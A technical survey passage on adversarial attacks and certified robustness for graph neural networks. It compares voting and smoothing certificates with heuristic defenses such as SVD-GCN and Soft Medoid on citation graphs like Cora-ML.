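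Against edge changes alone, self-training helped much more. On Cora-ML and PubMed with 800 pieces, certified accuracy with self-training started above the MLP's accuracy and fell slowly as the budget grew, while plain voting on Cora-ML started below the MLP. The certified budgets were very small with 60 pieces and much larger with 600. GCN, GAT and APPNP all benefited. Gosch and colleagues report an accuracy of around 76% before an attack.

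The MLP has 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML, so a voting classifier with 76% accuracy can guarantee at most about two points more than the MLP, whatever the budget. The voting classifier is also less accurate than an ordinary GCN, which reaches 78.8%.

### Ten real citations in each piece

If the graph is split into 800 pieces, each piece contains about ten of Cora-ML's citations, which touch at most 20 of the 2,810 papers. The first GNN is therefore almost an MLP, and its predictions come nearly entirely from the abstracts and the training labels. In their main experiments, Gosch and colleagues allow up to 20 times as many predicted edges as there are edges in the original graph, so the second GNN's input may contain about ten real citations and 160,000 predicted ones.

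Few of the votes on a paper use its own citations. The average paper in Cora-ML has 5.7 neighbours, so its citations fall in at most about six of the 800 pieces, and the votes from the other 794 or so use none of them. Real citations can still influence how each GNN trains, but ten edges among 843 labelled papers can have little effect.

The extra two points may come from 800 weak signals in the citations adding up. The predicted edges may also help by themselves, because they let the second GNN average the abstracts of papers that probably share a topic. These include unlabelled papers, from which the MLP baseline learns nothing. The comparison between the two models therefore mixes the effect of the citations with the effect of self-training.

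To separate them, one could train an MLP on the abstracts, add edges between papers that it confidently puts in the same class, and train a GCN on those edges alone. No change to the citations could affect this model, so its accuracy would be certified at every budget, with two training runs instead of 1,600. Gosch and colleagues do not report such a test. If this model also reached 76%, the voting certificate would be vacuous by the standard they apply to PGNNCert.

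They find that certificates keep improving as the number of pieces grows and write that, in theory, nothing limits the gain. But with 16,000 pieces, about 61% would contain no citations, so most votes would come from models given none. A unanimous vote would then certify a prediction against 8,000 changes, more than the 7,981 edges in the graph, so it would prove that deleting every citation leaves the prediction the same.

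One experiment suggests that the real edges have some influence. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs with 774 nodes and varied their homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. The structure certificates became useful at a homophily of about 60% and strong above 70%. If the real edges had no influence, homophily should hardly matter. But the experiment used 100 pieces and only as many predicted edges as the graph originally had, so it doesn't show whether the real edges also have influence on Cora-ML with 800 pieces and far more predicted edges.

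### Homophily, clean features and cost

The method's dependence on homophily limits which graphs it suits. Cora, with 81% homophily, is comfortably above the threshold. In a graph where edges mostly join different classes, such as a network of buyers and sellers, an edge between two nodes of the same predicted class would be misleading, and Gosch and colleagues leave such graphs to future work. Because the method adds the most confident pairs first, it also favours papers that the first GNN already classifies confidently. A paper with an ambiguous abstract may get no new edge, although real citations would be most informative for such a paper.

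The features have to be clean because every piece contains every abstract, so rewriting one can influence all 800 GNNs. The hash also uses the features, so a rewritten abstract can move all of that paper's edges to other pieces. An MLP needs clean features too, but plain voting with edges grouped into pieces by sender can limit the damage from a rewritten neighbour.

Self-training also removes the protection against injected nodes. In AGNNCert and PGNNCert, an injected node has no influence in a piece where it sends no messages. With self-training, an attacker could publish a paper whose abstract makes the first GNN very confident in its prediction. The method would then link that paper to others of the same predicted class in many pieces, even if it had no citations. Gosch and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming a fixed set of nodes.

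Adding predicted edges takes time as well. When the number of predicted edges equaled the number of edges in the original graph, each piece of Cora-ML took 1.9 seconds, or about 25 minutes for 800 pieces on one machine. Each piece of ogbn-arxiv took 68 seconds, so 800 pieces would take 15 hours. Useful certificates usually need several times as many predicted edges. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the structure certificate does not yet scale to graphs of that size. The pieces are independent, so several machines can share the work.

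Finally, they tested the 800-piece ensemble on its own against an actual attack. They computed harmful edges for a single GCN and inserted them before training the ensemble, whose accuracy barely changed. They attribute this partly to the attack, which was not designed for the ensemble, and partly to the division into pieces, which spreads the harmful edges over many GNNs. Accuracy would also barely change if the voters hardly used the citations. An adaptive attack would have to account for the hash, 800 training runs and the vote at once, and Gosch and colleagues consider designing one an open problem.

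## Certified radii compared with heuristic defenses under attack

A certificate gives a lower bound on the share of predictions that survive the worst allowed attack, and any actual attack gives an upper bound. Gosch and colleagues both certified and attacked their voting ensemble, so they have both bounds. Most defenses for GNNs have only an upper bound, because their developers attacked them but did not prove a lower bound.

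### Two bounds on one quantity

Let $T$ be the set of test nodes, $y_n$ the true class of node $n$, and $\mathcal{B}_r(G)$ the set of graphs within $r$ edge changes of $G$. Write $C_r$ for the certified accuracy when each node has its own certificate, and $A_r$ for the accuracy on a single attacked graph with at most $r$ changes. Then

$$C_r\ \le\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{n\in T}\min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}_r(G)}\mathbf{1}[f_n(G')=y_n]\ \le\ \min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}_r(G)}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}[f_n(G')=y_n]\ \le\ A_r.$$

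The two expressions in the middle are the true worst-case accuracies when each node is attacked separately and when a single attack targets all of them. Even a perfect certificate and a perfect attack could therefore give very different numbers if they assume different settings. A fair comparison matches a single-node certificate with a separate attack on each node, and a collective certificate with one attack on the whole test set.

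The threat models also have to match. Hojny and colleagues proved that most nodes in Cora are robust, but they considered only edge deletions and one rival class. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) also allowed additions, and its attacks changed virtually all the targeted predictions with at most twice as many edge changes as the target node had neighbours. The two results are consistent because adding an edge usually does more damage than deleting one.

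### Converting the budgets

Researchers usually state the budget of a global attack as a share of the graph's edges, whereas a certified radius is a number of edge changes for one prediction. In Cora-ML, 5% of the 7,981 citations is 399 changes. Each change affects two papers, so the average is 0.28 changes per paper. A single-node smoothing certificate for five changes gives no guarantee under this attack, even for a paper with only one changed edge nearby, because the graph has 399 changes in total. But it does cover an attacker who makes all five changes at one paper, which is about 18 times the average per paper in the global attack.

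The lower bound that matches this attack is a collective certificate with a budget of 399. Collective certificates are no stronger than single-node ones when the attacker can add edges freely, and most attacks mainly add edges. The voting certificate of Gosch and colleagues can certify 400 edge additions or deletions, but few of its votes on a paper's class use that paper's own citations.

For attacks on single nodes, researchers often set the budget relative to the node's degree. In a citation graph, a budget of 100% allows one edge change for a paper with one neighbour and 20 for a paper with 20. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to fool the model is usually proportional to the degree. With a budget of 100%, their attacks succeeded equally often against targets with one neighbour and targets with five. An average certified radius does not reflect this, because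 a radius of one edge is a much stronger guarantee for a paper with one neighbour than for a paper with 20.

Some papers also count each undirected edge twice. For example, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) lists 15,962 edges for Cora-ML. Dataset names can be misleading too. The graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues call Cora ML has 2,485 papers, 5,069 citations and 1,433 word features, which match the largest connected part of Cora. On that graph, 5% of the edges is about 253 changes.

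For a budget of one edge, running a GCN on all 3.9 million possible graphs gives its exact robustness, so separate upper and lower bounds are unnecessary. This takes only about four times as many runs as a smoothing certificate with a million samples. Mujkanovic and colleagues use a faster version as an attack, which repeatedly tries every flip that involves the target or one of its neighbours and makes the most harmful one. The first step misses only flips further out, which affect a GCN only through its degree weights. From the second change on, the search can miss harmful combinations, so its result is only an upper bound on robustness. Checking a smoothed classifier exhaustively would take far more computation, because each flip would need its own set of random graphs.

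### Seven defenses under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and picked seven, mostly the best-known in each category, before they ran any experiments. They then designed an attack for each one, assuming that the attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and every defensive step. They left out adversarial training, which makes adaptive poisoning attacks very computationally demanding.

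| Defense | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Drops edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Uses only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Weights each edge by how much of it the approximation keeps |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph while training a GCN | Targets several models with different random seeds |
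| GRAND | Spreads randomly masked features over several hops, then applies an MLP | Fixes the random seed and starts from a graph that fooled ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar hidden values | Computes gradients for the filtered edges too |
| RGCN | Treats hidden values as normal distributions and plays down uncertain ones | Follows the gradient directly, with a constant raised for numerical stability |
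| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted sum over neighbours with a soft median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that absent edges have a gradient |

Most of these attacks use gradients. The attacker gives every possible edge flip a value between 0 and 1, raises the values that increase the model's errors most, and keeps their total within the budget. The attacker then uses the values as probabilities to draw 100 graphs and keeps the most harmful one that obeys the budget. This can fail against a defense that makes the gradients useless without making the model more robust.

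SVD-GCN is an example. It keeps the 50 strongest patterns of connection in the graph, because the edges that Nettack adds tend to fall outside them. The gradient through this approximation is very unstable, so the researchers replace it with a simpler expression. If LRA is the low-rank approximation and $\delta A$ the attacker's change, they use

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\ \approx\ \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

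where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry and $P_{ii}$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of a change at node $i$ the approximation preserves. The resulting attack connects nodes of very high degree, probably because these dominate the strongest patterns. Changing 2% of the edges, about 100 citations, cut the accuracy of SVD-GCN to below 24%. The first working version of this attack took the researchers three days, and the one for Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

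To compare global attacks without choosing one budget, they plot the accuracy under the strongest attack at each budget and measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP. They stop where the curves meet, because beyond that point discarding the graph gives better accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they use the area under the whole curve. Gosch and colleagues apply the measure for global attacks to certificates.

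By these measures, adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended GCN whose training settings were also tuned, and most of the rest did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some cases, though a smaller one than their developers had reported.

Robustness measured under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, both for the GCN and for the defenses compared with it. Many researchers have refined attacks on the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably closer to the true value than that of a defense for which one team designed an attack. Further work on attacks would therefore probably lower the defenses' scores more than the GCN's.

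Adapting Nettack made it much stronger against many defenses that had resisted the standard version, so a good score against standard Nettack is weak evidence of robustness. Similarly, on the larger ogbn-arxiv graph, a filter based on feature similarity gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive one. That test used a single random seed.

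### Robust aggregation measured both ways

Geisler and colleagues start from the observation that a forged edge adds one more value to the sum that a node computes over its neighbours. A single extreme value can shift such a sum by any amount. They replace it with the Soft Medoid, which gives most weight to the values closest to all the others. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it computes

$$\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\right)},$$

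where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly it favours central values. Suppose a node's inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and an attacker adds 100. The mean jumps from 1.5 to 21.2. The Soft Medoid with $T=1$ gives 1.98, because the weight of the outlier is practically zero.

"Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation" proves that an attacker cannot push a node's aggregated value arbitrarily far while forged inputs make up less than half of the total weight. This guarantee is not a certificate, because the proof gives no number for how far the value can move, and the predicted class may still change. An attacker also needs few forged edges to reach half the weight at a node with few neighbours. In a citation graph, a paper with one citation has two inputs, itself and its neighbour, so two forged citations would make up half of the four. The method therefore first spreads each node's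 connections with PageRank weights, a technique called graph diffusion convolution (GDC), and keeps the 64 largest weights per node.

In 2020, they computed smoothing certificates for their model on Cora-ML, using 10,000 random graphs. They also attacked the models without smoothing, using changes computed on an ordinary GCN. In the table, PGD is the gradient attack described above, and the certified radii are averages over correctly classified papers.

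| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Targets that withstood Nettack (%) | Accuracy after PGD, 10% of edges (%) | Accuracy after PGD, 25% of edges (%) | Certified radius, additions | Certified radius, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3 | 18 | 72.4 | 61.9 | 0.25 | 5.37 |
| SVD-GCN | 77.2 | 64 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 0.11 | 3.14 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 77.5 | 26 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 0.02 | 5.43 |
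| RGCN | 79.3 | 35 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 0.15 | 5.03 |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T=0.2$ | 77.0 | 62 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 0.89 | 6.31 |

Under Nettack, SVD-GCN tied with the Soft Medoid as the best defense in the table. SVD-GCN's certified radii were smaller than those of the undefended GCN for both additions and deletions, and on CiteSeer its average radius for additions was zero. Two years later, the adaptive attack broke it completely. The certificates had correctly separated SVD-GCN from the Soft Medoid when the attacks had not. This is one case, and random noise may simply disturb a low-rank approximation more than it disturbs a GCN. However, none of the three older defenses in the table had a larger radius for additions than the GCN, and none stood out under adaptive attack.

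Geisler and colleagues report that the Soft Medoid improved robustness on Cora-ML by a factor of three. The average certified radius for additions rose from a quarter of an edge to just under one. Their measure, the sum of certified accuracies at all radii of one edge or more, rose from 0.21 to 0.66 for additions, so at most 66% of papers had a correct prediction certified against one added edge. The number of samples limited the possible gain, because with 10,000 random graphs and their noise settings, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than two additions or eight deletions.

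The same group then replaced the Soft Medoid with the Soft Median, which takes less computation. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) warns that this model, like most defenses, can give a false sense of robustness, and advises users to check it with both attacks and certificates. The group attacked the model directly and also found that it can improve certified robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced its measured robustness further by starting the gradient search from a graph that had fooled a GCN and using more edge deletions than against other models. Soft-Median-GDC was still one of the two defenses with some advantage over the GCN.

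Robust aggregation therefore did better than the alternatives in both kinds of test, but the certified radii and the attack results are not lower and upper bounds on the same model's robustness. The published radii are for smoothed models, while the attacks targeted unsmoothed ones, and the thorough adaptive attack targeted the successor model.

### Attacks on the certified models themselves

An attack on the smoothed classifier would show how much of the gap comes from the proof, but Mujkanovic and colleagues included no smoothed or voting classifier among their seven defenses, and Geisler and colleagues attacked only the base models. The clearest measurement is still Lee and colleagues' exhaustive check on images, which found that the guaranteed accuracy for two changed pixels was about 15 points below the true accuracy.

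A simple model of a GNN shows why the gap could be large for graphs too. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the GNN's prediction is correct unless at least $k$ of the attacker's added edges survive.

- If $k=1$, four added edges defeat the vote, because at least one of them survives in 59% of the random graphs.
- If $k=2$, the attacker needs nine, because with eight the chance that two or more survive is 49.7%.

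The certificate covers at most three added edges in both cases because it has to allow for $k=1$. It is hard to guess whether a real GCN is closer to the first case. At this noise level, the average Cora-ML paper keeps only about one real neighbour, so a single surviving added edge could well determine the prediction.

Testing a smoothed classifier empirically would require an adaptive attack on its vote, and randomness makes such attacks harder to compute. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GRAND, its changing random masks made the search so noisy that they fixed the random seed. For a smoothed classifier, the attacker would have to average the gradient over many random graphs at every step and check each candidate attack with a new vote.

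When a defense votes over fixed pieces of the graph, the votes are exact and the bounds on accuracy under attack are closer together. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert's certified accuracy for 12 changed edges is only 8.7 points below its accuracy without an attack, so it can understate the worst-case accuracy by at most 8.7 points. The published test with Metattack does not narrow this gap because it makes 40 changes, more than can be certified with 60 pieces.

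### Falling scores and small guarantees

Supporters of certificates point to the record of heuristic defenses, and the 40% average drop under adaptive attack supports their case. Newer defenses also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. Abbahaddou also proposes RobustCRF, which corrects a trained GNN's predictions on the assumption that similar graphs should receive similar predictions. An attacker who knows about the correction can look for graphs on which it fails, so an attack computed on the uncorrected GNN is weak evidence of how robust the defended one is.

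The main objection to certificates is that the guaranteed budgets are too small to matter, and the figures for added edges support it. The best average radius in the table above is less than one edge, and a budget that small could be checked exhaustively on an unsmoothed GCN without any certificate. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their strongest attacks mostly add edges, whereas certificates are strongest for deletions. The average deletion radius of five or six edges is more useful against forged citations that are already in the graph, since the average Cora-ML paper has about that many neighbours.

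Larger radii can also come with lower accuracy. The Soft Medoid model with the largest radii was 5.3 points less accurate than the GCN before any attack. A milder version with $T=1$ matched the GCN's 82.3% and still had an average radius for additions of 0.66, so the loss of accuracy depends on how much robustness the user wants. At the large budgets that voting certificates and heavy noise can reach, the model has so few real edges left that the MLP becomes a serious alternative.

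Certificates cover only small budgets, but that does not make heuristic defenses a better choice. Under adaptive attack, most heuristic defenses showed no clear gain over a tuned GCN, so a user who rejects certificates usually loses a small guarantee for no clear benefit. High scores at large budgets are also suspect for both kinds of defense. With a budget of twice a node's degree, an attacker can add enough neighbours to outnumber the real ones two to one. A model that keeps its prediction there may be over-robust, meaning that it ignores changes that should alter its answer.

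Heuristic defenses and certification can also be combined. Robust aggregation changes the base classifier, and smoothing can then certify the result without a new proof. Attacks on the smoothed model limit how much any proof can certify. If an attack changes half of the predictions by altering five edges, no proof can certify more than the other half against five edge changes.

### Certified radii as a guide for attackers

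An attacker can use certified radii to choose targets. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, compute smoothing radii for a graph's nodes, both for changes made before training and for changes made after it. They then build a loss function that concentrates an existing attack on nodes with small radii. They report that this significantly strengthened the original attacks.

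The gain comes from dividing a shared budget better. Suppose flipping the predictions for four papers takes 1, 2, 5 and 8 changes, their neighbourhoods do not overlap, and the attacker has 8 changes. Using all of them on the most stable paper flips one prediction, while starting with the most fragile flips three. Cross-entropy, a common attack loss, also divides the budget badly because it keeps rewarding the attacker for papers that the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore prefer a loss that levels off once a prediction is clearly wrong.

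The radii need not be accurate for this purpose, because a ranking that is right more often than not still saves budget. A small radius may reflect a loose proof rather than a fragile prediction, and the attacked GNN may not be the smoothed model that the radius describes.

Certificates remain valid when an attacker uses the radii to choose targets. Keeping the radii secret would help the model's owner little, because anyone who can train a similar GNN on the same public graph can estimate them. The owner can also rank predictions by radius to decide which ones a person should check first.
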